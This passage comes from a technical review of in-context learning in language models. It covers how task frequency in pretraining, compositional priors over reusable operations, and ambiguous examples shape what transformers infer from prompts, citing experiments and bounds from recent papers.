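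These results are also not about a prior over tasks, because the training data contained a single fixed labelling. A network that knew this labelling exactly would not have needed the labels in the context. The networks probably used the context because copying a label is easier to learn than memorizing thousands of them.

If so, the preference for copying should weaken as training continues. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended training from 500,000 steps to as many as 50 million. In-context learning peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, even though the context always contained the answer. Training on more classes slowed the decline. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, but with an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. A moderate penalty on large network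 weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least within the length of the experiments.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) revised this explanation. It found that two-layer networks ended up using memorized associations to choose among the labels in the context, rather than relying on memory alone, and they failed if the context lacked the right label. This final strategy shared parts of the network with in-context learning and helped it develop. Networks trained from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve learned much more slowly.

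The decline is also avoidable. In-context learning persisted, in both the small networks and 12-layer ones, when the matching image in the context was identical to the one in the question. Text often repeats names and phrases exactly. Neither paper tested large language models, so the experiments don't show that long pretraining would make such models worse at learning from prompts.

Recent work has moved from studying exact matches to studying degrees of similarity. *Contrast Matters* (2026) varies how closely the context resembles the target in real language tasks, and reports that contrast within a context separates in-context learning from indiscriminate label copying.

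### Rare tasks in language model pretraining

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled how often a task appeared in a realistic pretraining run. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens and inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Each instance consisted of two arbitrary tokens and an answer. Task frequency ranged from about a thousand instances per batch to one every ten batches.

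As Pan and colleagues found with facts, the models learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned rarer ones. Larger models also did better on the half of the instances that Huang and colleagues had held back, so this was more than memorization.

Their explanation starts from a simpler network that learns several regression tasks. Each task has features of different strengths, and a feature's usefulness is its strength multiplied by the task's frequency. A network with room for $N$ features does best by keeping the $N$ most useful. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and both have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's fourth feature has a usefulness of 0.059, which is more than the 0.05 of the rare task's first feature. The network therefore learns nothing about the rare task unless it has room for at least five features, however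 long it trains.

Timing also matters. When Huang and colleagues kept the overall frequency the same but inserted the instances in widely spaced groups, the models learned less. Between groups, training on common text partly erased what smaller models had learned, while larger models retained more. Clustering instances within a context therefore encourages learning from that context, but clustering them in training batches that are far apart makes the task harder to store in the weights.

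These tests had no examples in the prompt, so they measured knowledge in the weights rather than in-context learning. They still suggest a limit to the $\log(1/p)$ formula. If a task is too rare for a model to learn during pretraining, the model cannot retrieve it, however clearly the prompt indicates it, and could succeed only by learning the task from the examples in the prompt.

### Do frequent terms mean frequent tasks?

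Researchers can't set the frequency of tasks in an existing corpus, so they have counted words and numbers instead. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted numbers in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus, and tested models trained on it. Given two worked examples, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J answered 36% of multiplication problems correctly. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than when it was in the least frequent tenth, though even those rarer numbers appeared millions of times. For addition, accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points.

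Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the gap, and frequent numbers may be easier for other reasons, such as being small or round. Even if frequency did cause the whole gap, it would be the frequency of the numbers, not of the task. Every question in the comparison was a multiplication problem, so the task's prior probability was the same throughout.

In a variant of the experiment, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. As the number of examples increased from two to sixteen, accuracy rose from 8% to 26%, and the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers grew from 18 to 39 points. More examples presumably made the operation clearer, but they helped most with numbers the model already handled well. In contrast, the gap disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires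 appending a zero.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used a more specific count for factual questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. With four examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of such documents increased from 10 to 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people were more accurate when there were fewer such documents, so the rarer questions were probably not harder in themselves.

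Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents. The count of relevant documents is imperfect, since only about 60% of a sample of them contained useful information, but it predicts accuracy much better than counts of single names. When the names in the question and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either name alone no longer predicted accuracy.

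These models are old, and their accuracies are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the distinction between terms and tasks does not depend on the model. Counts of numbers or names help predict how well a model performs a task on particular inputs, but they are weak evidence of how often the task occurs. The number 24 appears in dates, prices and addresses that have nothing to do with multiplication, and a writer can pose a multiplication problem without using any digits. Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks because instances of a natural task take so many forms that its frequency is hard to measure.

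## What changes when tasks are built from reusable parts?

A task can be rare even when all its parts are common. Few web pages contain a Portuguese recipe translated into English with its quantities converted to ounces and its ingredients sorted alphabetically, but translations, unit conversions and alphabetical lists are each common. A *composite task* like this one combines simpler operations that also occur in other tasks.

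Suppose there are ten operations, and every task applies five of them in a row, with repeats allowed. This gives $10^5$, or 100,000, possible tasks. If a corpus contains 1,000 of them, a prior that lists only those tasks assigns zero probability to the other 99,000, so no prompt could lead a Bayesian reader to infer any of them. Adding more tasks to the list hardly helps, because each additional operation in a task multiplies the number of possible tasks by ten.

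A prior over parts avoids this problem. If each operation has probability 1/10 at every step, every five-step task has probability $p = 1/100{,}000$, whether or not it appeared in the corpus. The evidence needed to overcome this low prior, $\log(1/p)$, is 2.3 nats per step, or 11.5 nats in total. At 0.5 nats of evidence per example, a reader would need about 23 examples to infer a five-step task and 46 to infer a ten-step task. The number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the evidence needed to infer each one grows only in proportion to its *description length*, the number of parts needed to specify it.

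A complete list of all 100,000 five-step tasks would assign the same probabilities as the prior over parts, but a learner would have to see every task to compile it. Each operation occurs in about 41% of the tasks, so even a small sample contains every operation many times. The prior over parts could also serve as the base distribution of a Pitman–Yor process, so that each new task would be a new combination of familiar operations.

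### A grammar that generates tasks

*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) applies this idea to text. It starts from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols until only words are left. For example, one rule might expand a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. If each rule has a probability, the grammar generates random trees.

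Their *Compositional Attribute Grammar* adds a second stage, which turns the tree into text and passes objects between its branches. For example, one node might take a country $x$ and look up its capital $y$, and the branches below it might write out both names. Because the branches share $x$ and $y$, the capital matches the country. A loop node higher in the tree could repeat this for several countries.

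The description length $D$ of a tree is its number of nodes. A tree with $D$ nodes has probability at least $e^{-\rho D}$, where $\rho$ is a constant that depends on the grammar. If every rule has probability at least 1/10, for instance, $\rho$ can be $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

A few-shot prompt applies one operation to many inputs, so the cost of repetition is crucial. Hahn and Goyal define the *iteration complexity* $R_n$ as the number of extra nodes a tree needs to repeat an operation on $n$ different objects, compared with performing it once. (The full definition also corrects for the choice of objects.) With a loop node that always repeats its branch $n$ times, $R_n=1$. If the length of the loop is random,

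$$R_n\le 1+\frac1\rho\log\frac{1}{P(\text{at least }n\text{ repetitions})}.$$

If a loop has a 1% chance of running at least 100 times and $\rho=2.3$, repeating an operation 100 times takes at most three extra nodes, however complicated the operation is.

### Why the total number of errors is limited

Consider a prompt with $n$ pairs of an input and an output, all produced by a function whose tree has $D$ nodes. An ideal predictor guesses each output from the pairs before it. Hahn and Goyal prove that, averaged over the choice of inputs, the total number of wrong guesses is at most of the order of

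$$R_n+D.$$

The proof starts with a tree that generates the whole prompt, using $D$ nodes for the function, $R_n$ for the repetition and a few for the layout. The predictor therefore gives the prompt a probability of at least $e^{-\rho(R_n+D+c)}$ times the probability of choosing those particular inputs, where $c$ collects the constants. No predictor could avoid the loss from the choice of inputs, and subtracting it leaves a loss of at most $\rho(R_n+D+c)$ nats on all the outputs together.

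If the predictor guesses wrongly, it must have given the right output a probability of 1/2 or less. Each error therefore uses up at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, nats, so

$$\text{errors}\le\frac{\rho\,(R_n+D+c)}{\ln 2}.$$

With $\rho=2.3$, each extra node in the function raises this limit by 3.3 errors over the whole prompt. If $R_n$ stays constant as the prompt grows, the average error rate falls at least as fast as $1/n$. It still falls to zero if $R_n$ grows like $\log n$. A loop that stops with probability 1/2 after each repetition makes $R_n$ grow in proportion to $n$, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee.

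A plain context-free grammar fails this test because it expands each branch separately. To repeat a five-node operation 20 times, it needs 20 branches with about 100 nodes in total, and nothing makes the later branches match the first. The overhead grows with the size of the operation, so no finite $R_n$ works for all operations. Such a grammar can include a special rule for listing countries with their capitals, but it can't have one for each of an unlimited number of functions. Natural language has constructions that repeat an operation with little overhead, such as "Anna ordered tea, Ben coffee and Clara juice".

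The guarantee also holds when the corpus contains unhelpful text. Hahn and Goyal consider a rule that imitates a few-shot prompt but ends it with a random answer. After $n$ examples, the ideal predictor then gives wrong answers a total probability of about $1/n$, so learning slows down but doesn't stop. However, such text changes the constants in the bound, and nobody knows these constants for web text, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many examples a real prompt needs.

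Writing out intermediate results, known as *chain-of-thought prompting*, improves the bound. If a task applies one function and then another, the bound for a prompt without the intermediate result depends on the description length of the whole combination. When the intermediate result comes before the final answer, the bound for each step depends only on that step's function, on average over the other function. Putting the intermediate result after the answer doesn't help, because the model still has to produce the answer in one step.

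### Random programs and hidden Markov models

Hahn and Goyal tested the theory on small transformers, with 14 to 85 million parameters, in an artificial world of 30 objects and ten functions that map objects to objects. They built four corpora of 500 million tokens each from this world. Small random programs with loops, variables and "if" statements generated the first. Five hidden Markov models generated the second, as in Xie and colleagues' corpus, and the third used a new hidden Markov model for every document. The fourth consisted of prompts that each listed inputs and outputs of a single function.

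The network trained on five hidden Markov models failed on all the test tasks. The network trained on ready-made prompts succeeded only at applying a single function, which was the task those prompts demonstrated. The network trained with a new hidden Markov model for every document scored above chance on some tasks that combined several conditions. Only the network trained on programs scored above chance in every group of tasks, and it was almost perfect on the simpler ones.

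The corpus with a new hidden Markov model for every document is a better comparison than the corpus with only five models, because it is very diverse but lacks unlimited composition. It helped, but less than the programs did.

Other results agree with the theory. Tasks with longer descriptions generally needed longer prompts. Adding functions made learning harder, but raising the number of objects to 300 did not. Removing loops or variables from the programs made in-context learning impossible, while removing "if" statements had no visible effect. When Hahn and Goyal removed every document that happened to contain a valid test prompt (fewer than 0.02% of the total), the network's accuracies stayed much the same.

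Two of the ten functions never appeared in the same program. Networks could still use both in tasks with several conditions, and their performance dropped significantly only on some of the most complicated tasks. Even the largest network could not apply one of these functions to the other's output in a single step, but the smallest could when the examples included the intermediate result first. The networks had therefore learned parts they could combine, but combined them reliably only when each part's output was written out.

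Each program repeats a great deal within its document, but different documents share no grammar or vocabulary conventions, unlike natural texts, which share much of their structure. The experiments show that composition can produce in-context learning, but not how much it produces when models train on web text.

### How many combinations must a learner see?

In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many composite tasks a learner must train on to handle all of them. Each task has $T$ steps with $k$ possible operations at each, so there are $k^T$ tasks. An operation determines the probabilities of its step's output, given the input and all earlier outputs. The examples show the output of every step.

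Their theorem requires

$$k\ln(100\,kT)$$

training tasks, drawn independently with every task equally likely. With ten operations and five steps, this is only 86 of the 100,000 tasks. After $n$ random tasks, the chance that a particular operation has never occurred at a particular step is at most $e^{-n/k}$. There are $kT$ combinations of operation and step, and with the required number of tasks, the chance that any of them is missing falls to 1%.

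The theorem also assumes unlimited examples of each training task and operations whose output distributions always differ by at least $c$ in total variation (a distance between 0 and 1). Under these assumptions, $2\ln(100\,Tn)/c^2$ examples of a new task are enough to identify it with 98% probability. For the 86 training tasks and $c=1/2$, this also comes to 86 examples. The theorem proves that some learner can do this, but not that a transformer will.

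Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on parity problems. Each task has a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. With 15 bits and seven secret positions, networks trained on 122 tasks got more than 95% of answers right on about 6,400 unseen tasks. The examples showed the running result after each secret position. In a smaller version with two secret positions, networks trained without these intermediate results did only slightly better than chance, however many tasks they trained on.

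Visible steps help because they separate the inference problem into parts. If the operations at different steps are independent under the prior, the posterior is a product,

$$p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T\mid\text{examples})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(\theta_t\mid\text{examples}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the operation at step $t$. In the earlier case, a reader can compare ten operations at each of five steps instead of comparing 100,000 sequences of operations. A reader who sees only final answers could still compare the sequences, but a learner would first have to discover the operations from those answers.

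Which tasks are missing from training can matter more than how many are missing. In parity problems with ten bits and three secret positions, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every task that used positions 4 and 6 together. Accuracy on those tasks was still 96.2%. They then removed only the tasks in which position 5 came second, and accuracy on these fell to 45.6%, no better than guessing. The networks had seen position 5 at other steps but did not transfer what they had learned to the second. In effect, they had learned a separate set of operations for each step, and an operation missing from one of those sets causes the same problem as a task missing from a list.

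The same approach worked for chains of additions and multiplications, where training on a few hundred tasks was enough for the model to generalize to more than 33 million. It also worked for translating a word through a series of languages, but the number of training tasks needed grew linearly with the length of the chain, not logarithmically. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this is because errors accumulate from step to step, which their theorem doesn't account for.

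### Skills that models learn but don't combine

Pretrained language models often fail to combine two skills that a prompt demonstrates separately. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, marked words with an asterisk to request capital letters and put pairs of words in parentheses to request that they change places. After separate examples of each rule, a query used both. Given "( \* bell \* ford )", the intended answer is "FORD BELL". These are the results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters on this and three other pairs of tasks:

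| Tasks combined | Accuracy on each alone | Combined, after separate examples | Combined, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word; add one to a number beside it | 99%, 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Capitalize two words and swap them | 100%, 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Add two numbers written as words and capitalize | 99%, 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Two kinds of modular and ordinary arithmetic | 43%, 90% | 1% | 12% |

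The model did well when the two operations applied to different parts of the input. It did much worse on the three tasks where both applied to the same words, although it did two of them perfectly when given combined examples. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also failed on an example that combined capitalizing and swapping.

Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about linear attention, which shows that two skills combine if each depends on its own coordinates of the input. This fits the first row of the table. But their mathematical model computes the two results side by side and never applies one operation to the output of another, so it is less informative about tasks with several steps.

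Adding examples of separate skills can make a model worse at combining them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on prompts that mixed examples of single skills with examples that combined two. When the number of examples of each single skill rose from 2 to 30, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on combined queries fell by 7.5 percentage points. The models often applied just one of the two skills, and more examples of a skill made them more likely to apply only that one. They seemed to treat a query that needed both skills as an instance of whichever task was most common in the prompt.

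The cost of ignoring the parts is easy to calculate. Liu and colleagues show that, if a learner treats the combination as one unstructured task, its error after $n$ combined examples is at most

$$\frac{T\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $k$ is again the number of possible operations. The term $T\ln k$ is the 11.5 nats from the counting argument. If the learner knows which step each example illustrates, the number of examples needed per step grows only with $\ln k+\ln T$. With ten operations, $\delta=5\%$ and a target error of 10%, a five-step task takes about 145 examples without this knowledge and about 70 with it. (The second figure assumes that any two operations differ on more than 10% of inputs.) For a 50-step task, the figures are about 1,180 and 92.

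Ordinary chain-of-thought examples did not reliably solve the problem, because models sometimes performed both operations in a step that called for one. Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps and rewrote each separate example as a combined one with missing steps. This raised Mistral 8x7B's average accuracy to 87.5%, from 77.6% with ordinary chain-of-thought examples and 71.2% without intermediate steps. The gain was smaller or absent for some other models, including the smallest Llama 2. They did not test the strongest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.

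Training can teach a network to use separate examples in this way. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on the functions $a^x$, $b^x$ and $b^{a^x}$, all modulo 59. Some networks saw sequences with examples of the first function, then the second, then the combined function. On new pairs of $a$ and $b$, these networks made far fewer errors on their first query on the combined function than networks that had never seen the simple and combined functions in the same sequence.

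Lee and colleagues could also read the intermediate values for the combined task from the first group's activations, but much less well from the second group's. When the simple examples used different values of $a$ and $b$ from the combined ones, networks trained with short combined sections failed, which confirms that they relied on the parts. Networks trained with longer combined sections used the simple examples for the first query but also learned directly from the combined examples. Both groups had trained on the same functions, so it mattered whether the parts appeared in the same context as their combination.

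### From copying to combining

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which copying an example and combining definitions lead to different answers. Each prompt assigns endings to four words, such as "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". It then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must complete the fourth, "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt uses new words and endings, so no model could have memorized the answer.

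Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to these two answers. Six models gave at least 70% of the two answers' total probability to the copy, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Size doesn't explain the split, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia favoured copying and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 favoured combining. When the models wrote the answer without a list of options, those that favoured copying were right on at most 5% of prompts, and those that favoured combining were right on 30–93%.

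These results are much better than the failures on separately demonstrated skills would suggest. One likely reason is that each prompt includes three examples of how two endings combine, whereas the prompts with separate skills included none. The models are also generally newer.

To find out what determined the answers, Yang and colleagues blocked the network's attention either to the requested value ("many" in the example) or to the conflicting ending in the closest example. Whichever block changed the preference between the two answers more identified the part of the prompt with more control. OLMo-2-7B has public checkpoints from throughout its training, so they could date each change:

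| Behaviour | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Gives the right ending for the first feature alone (70% of prompts) | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt (50%) | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second feature alone (70%) | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains more control than the closest example | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first of four more often than chance (25%) | 1.46 trillion |
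| Writes the missing combination without options (15%) | 3.59 trillion |

On a second set of prompts, the model reached the accuracy threshold at 1.79 trillion tokens, still long after the change in control. The model had therefore learned the separate parts more than a trillion tokens before it could regularly choose their new combination. The exact gaps depend on the thresholds Yang and colleagues chose, and 15% success at writing the answer is a low threshold.

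This order is common but not universal. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Comma, followed it closely. In an older OLMo model, however, control changed back and forth and settled only after accuracy had started to rise. When Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with codes, OLMo-2-7B's control and accuracy changed at about the same time. They also fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task, and the two changes happened together or accuracy rose first.

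They then tested which training text causes the change by training SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on another billion tokens. In one version, 3% of the text consisted of synthetic documents that defined endings, asked for combinations and gave the answers. The model's share of correct answers rose from almost zero to 99.4%. Other versions instead added real passages that defined a term and later used it. With these, the model got 1.3% right, the same as with ordinary text.

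The difference may come from whether the definition helps to predict later words. An exercise about endings is almost impossible to complete without the definitions, whereas ordinary writing that defines a term usually gives other clues when the term is used later. This explanation is only plausible, because the synthetic documents also had the same general format as the test. In a smaller model, documents that asked only for combinations already shown on another word worked as well as those that asked for missing ones, so practice with missing combinations was not essential.

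Suppressing the tendency to copy was not enough either. Yang and colleagues took ten parts of the smaller network that favoured the copied answer and penalized their attention to the closest example's ending. That attention fell almost to zero, but the network still never produced the missing combination.

The synthetic documents changed the larger model's loss on educational web pages by at most 0.0005 nats. Two models can therefore predict such text almost equally well even though one combines definitions nearly every time and the other almost never does. A low loss does not guarantee that a model has learned to combine parts, even if the process that generated its corpus combined them.

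### Do trained models have a prior over parts?

Description length depends on which operations count as single parts. Hahn and Goyal note that converting dollars to Chinese yuan could be one operation, or a multiplication followed by a change of unit. Counting tasks on the web poses a similar but more severe problem, since the same text could be counted as one task or as several billion. Description lengths vary less when each of two sets of operations can easily express the other. If every operation in either set takes at most three operations from the other, description lengths under the two sets differ by at most a factor of three. Researchers still have to choose a set of parts before they can measure description lengths in real text, and so far they have done this only for artificial tasks.

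To support composition, a prior must do more than include familiar operations. It must give some probability to arrangements of them that never occurred in training, and it must treat an operation as the same one wherever it appears, which the parity networks failed to do. It must also give high probability to repeating an arrangement on new inputs. Otherwise, the arrangement shared by the examples in a few-shot prompt will look like a coincidence.

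Some trained models behave as if they had such a prior for particular kinds of task. Qwen3-8B ranked the right combination of endings first on every prompt, and a finite list of memorized tasks can't explain this because the definitions were new each time. But there is little evidence of one general prior over operations and their combinations, because practice in one format helped little in others. Yang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the synthetic documents, and all five then wrote the right made-up word on at least 91% of prompts. None reliably improved on SCAN, a test of combining simple commands, and two got worse, though narrow fine-tuning can damage other abilities, which may have hidden some benefit. By contrast, rewriting real documents as exercises that define labels and then ask about them raised SmolLM2's accuracy by 17.6 percentage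 points on a question-classification test with made-up labels in place of the usual ones, but didn't change its performance on made-up words.

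## What happens when the examples fit more than one task?

The example "2 → 4" fits doubling, squaring and adding two. If the next input is 3, these tasks give 6, 9 and 5. A prompt is *ambiguous* between two tasks if both fit every example in it but give different answers to the query. A prior over tasks built from reusable operations makes this common, because several combinations of operations can often fit the same few examples.

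### When examples stop helping

Suppose that the prior gives doubling a probability of 0.5, adding two 0.3 and squaring 0.2. All three tasks turn 2 into 4 with certainty, so after $n$ copies of the example the odds of doubling against squaring are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.2}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{1}\Big)^n=2.5.$$

A hundred copies of the same example leave the prior odds unchanged. Label noise doesn't change them either if it affects both tasks equally. The example "0 → 0" would rule out adding two but leave these odds at 2.5, while "3 → 6" would show which task is correct.

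Proofs that the posterior concentrates on the true task don't apply here, because they need examples to favour that task on average. Xie and colleagues' distinguishability condition, for instance, fails if another task makes the same predictions as the true one. Whether more examples resolve the ambiguity therefore depends on the inputs. If inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, doubling and squaring agree only on 0 and 2, so three examples all fit both tasks 0.8% of the time. If every input is a 0 or a 2, both tasks fit no matter how many examples there are.

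*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that further context from the same source cannot increase task ambiguity on average. But ambiguity can stay the same, as it does when the added examples only repeat "2 → 4".

The prior then determines the prediction. A predictor trained on log loss assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 6, 5 and 9. One trained on squared error predicts their weighted average, 6.3, which is wrong under all three tasks. A language model that always writes its most probable answer writes 6 whether the prior probability of doubling is 0.5 or 0.99, so it can give the same answer every time even when the prior only weakly favors that answer.

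### Choosing between families of functions

Many experiments use a two-level prior, which picks a family of functions and then a function from that family. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on two families of regression tasks with ten weights. The first weight was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a standard Gaussian. The labels had no noise, so both families could fit up to nine examples perfectly. At every prompt length, the weights implied by the transformer's predictions were almost identical to the exact posterior mean. That mean averages the two families' estimates, so the network doesn't need to identify the family before solving the task.

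Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on a mixture of two families of regression tasks, one using all 20 inputs and the other only two. Given 16 examples, it did about as well on each family as a transformer trained on that family alone. On tasks that used about four inputs, which belonged to neither family, its predictions fell between those of the two single-family transformers.

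This did not extend to other combinations. A transformer trained on straight lines and sine waves could fit either, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a sum of the two and both parts were large. The training prior gives such sums zero probability, so the examples fit no task in the prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the model should predict. The failure therefore isn't evidence against the Bayesian account, but it shows how little the network could do outside the function families it was trained on.

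### Where does a preference for simple tasks come from?

The odds between two fully specified tasks stay fixed while they agree on the examples, but the odds between two families of tasks can change even when each family contains a task that fits every example. Suppose one family multiplies its input $x$ by a whole number from 0 to 9, and the other computes $ax+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The families start out equally likely, as do the tasks within each. The example "2 → 4" fits one of the ten tasks in the first family and three of the hundred in the second, so the odds become 10 to 3 in favour of multiplication. Adding "3 → 6" leaves only one fitting task in each family and raises the odds to 10 to 1.

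Statisticians call this *Bayesian Occam's razor*. A flexible family spreads its probability over more possible data, so it gives less to the data that actually appeared. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested it with Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the last $s$ symbols. Every chain with $s=1$ is also a special case of a chain with $s=3$. For a long sequence of $T$ symbols from an alphabet of size $V$, the log probability under the whole family is approximately

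$$\text{best fit}-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

The fraction is half the number of free probabilities. With two symbols, $s=1$ has two free probabilities and $s=3$ has eight, so the penalty is greater for the larger family.

Transformers trained on both kinds of chain used only the last symbol when the prompt came from the simpler kind, and the last three when it came from the more complex kind. Transformers trained only on the complex chains did not favor the simpler kind. Similarly, in regression, when 10 to 19 examples fitted both a 10-weight rule and many 20-weight rules, a network trained on both families stayed close to the 10-weight rule.

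Panwar and colleagues traced the preference more directly to the training data. They trained transformers on sums of waves with frequencies from 1 to 10. When every function used all ten frequencies, the networks favoured none of them after two examples. The researchers then trained transformers on a mixture of ten families of functions, the first limited to frequency 1, the second to frequencies 1 and 2, and so on. Frequency 1 appeared in every family and frequency 10 in only one, and the networks favoured low frequencies on short prompts. When high frequencies were more common in the mixture, the networks favoured high frequencies instead.

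Another experiment by Panwar and colleagues complicates their conclusion that transformers add no bias of their own. They trained networks on lists of 128 to 2,048 regression tasks, using Raventós and colleagues' set-up. The networks first matched ridge regression on new tasks, then moved away from it as training continued. This fits Wurgaft and colleagues' account, in which a penalty on complexity dominates early in training.

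Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, derive a preference for simplicity from the training loss. One way to compress a dataset is to encode each example using a predictor fitted to the earlier ones. An example with predicted probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the total, called the *prequential code length*, is the same sum as the next-token log loss. A learner that fits needlessly complicated rules predicts badly after only a few examples, which adds bits, so minimizing the loss favours learners that find simple rules that fit.

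They compared this objective with one that trains the same kind of network to predict a label already in its prompt. The usual objective gave better predictions on new inputs when prompts were short, but the difference disappeared with long prompts. Given 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, the network trained on the alternative objective fitted curves with unnecessary higher powers.

However, this account doesn't measure simplicity independently of the prior. The code with the shortest average length uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a task with prior probability $p$, so doubling takes 1 bit in the opening example and squaring takes 2.3. "Simple" then largely means "common in training", which fits the reversal Panwar and colleagues produced. The benefit also depends on what the training covered. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4 predicted worse than a baseline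 that used only the frequencies of the labels in the prompt.

### Which task do language models choose?

Ambiguous examples also occur naturally in language. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) includes "let: let", which fits both copying a word and putting it in the past tense. In another example, "university: 大学", the translation is correct in both Japanese and Chinese.

The first systematic tests used GPT-3 models. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) labelled positive film reviews "1" and negative restaurant reviews "0", so the labels could stand for either sentiment or subject. They then tested which feature the models were using with reviews that separated the two, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both the base model and an instruction-tuned version strongly favoured sentiment over subject,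 and over other features such as length or punctuation. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the base model tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the tuned model used meaning.

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the alternative feature instead of the standard one. These are the average shares of test cases in which they did so:

| Change to the prompt | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
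|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight of 16 examples fit only that feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Eight examples that contradicted the standard feature helped the tuned model less than explanations did. As with flipped labels, a strong prior and an expectation of unreliable labels could explain this. But the effect also depended on the feature. When the labels named the feature, the tuned model sorted sentence pairs by genre (government or fiction) 95.5% of the time, but by whether the sentences shared words only 36% of the time. Its prior may have given very little weight to sorting by shared words.

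Models can learn to handle ambiguity better. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", where the label might depend on the animal or the outdoor location. Across 20 examples, the best GPT-3 model trained on human feedback identified the intended feature more accurately than people did, though less accurately than an ideal Bayesian reader. Fine-tuning base GPT-3 on just 272 ambiguous prompts made it match that model on features absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts of the same kind did not help.

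More recent models still depend heavily on which examples they see. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of numbers. The examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4" fit choosing either the first number or the even one, and the model chose the even number 0% of the time. Changing the second example to "[3, 4] → 4" raised this to 94%. Choosing the first number was an equally valid reading of the original examples, though the paper treats the 0% as a failure. The figure also doesn't measure how strongly the model preferred that reading, since accuracy counts only its final answers.

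The model's internal activity gives a little more information. Some of its attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the prompt) produce outputs that translate into words describing a task, such as "first". Ambiguous prompts weakened the signals for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing task, as we would expect if the model weighed both tasks.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that identify the rule, using models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. The models were more accurate on both tasks when the examples identified the rule, and this advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. This agrees with the calculation for "2 → 4", where only examples that distinguish between the tasks add evidence.

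Whether language models prefer the *simplest* task is less clear. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven bits whose labels matched both the first bit and the majority of three bits. When the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 followed the first bit. That rule is simpler, but it is probably also more common in text, so the test can't show whether GPT-4 preferred it for its simplicity or its frequency.

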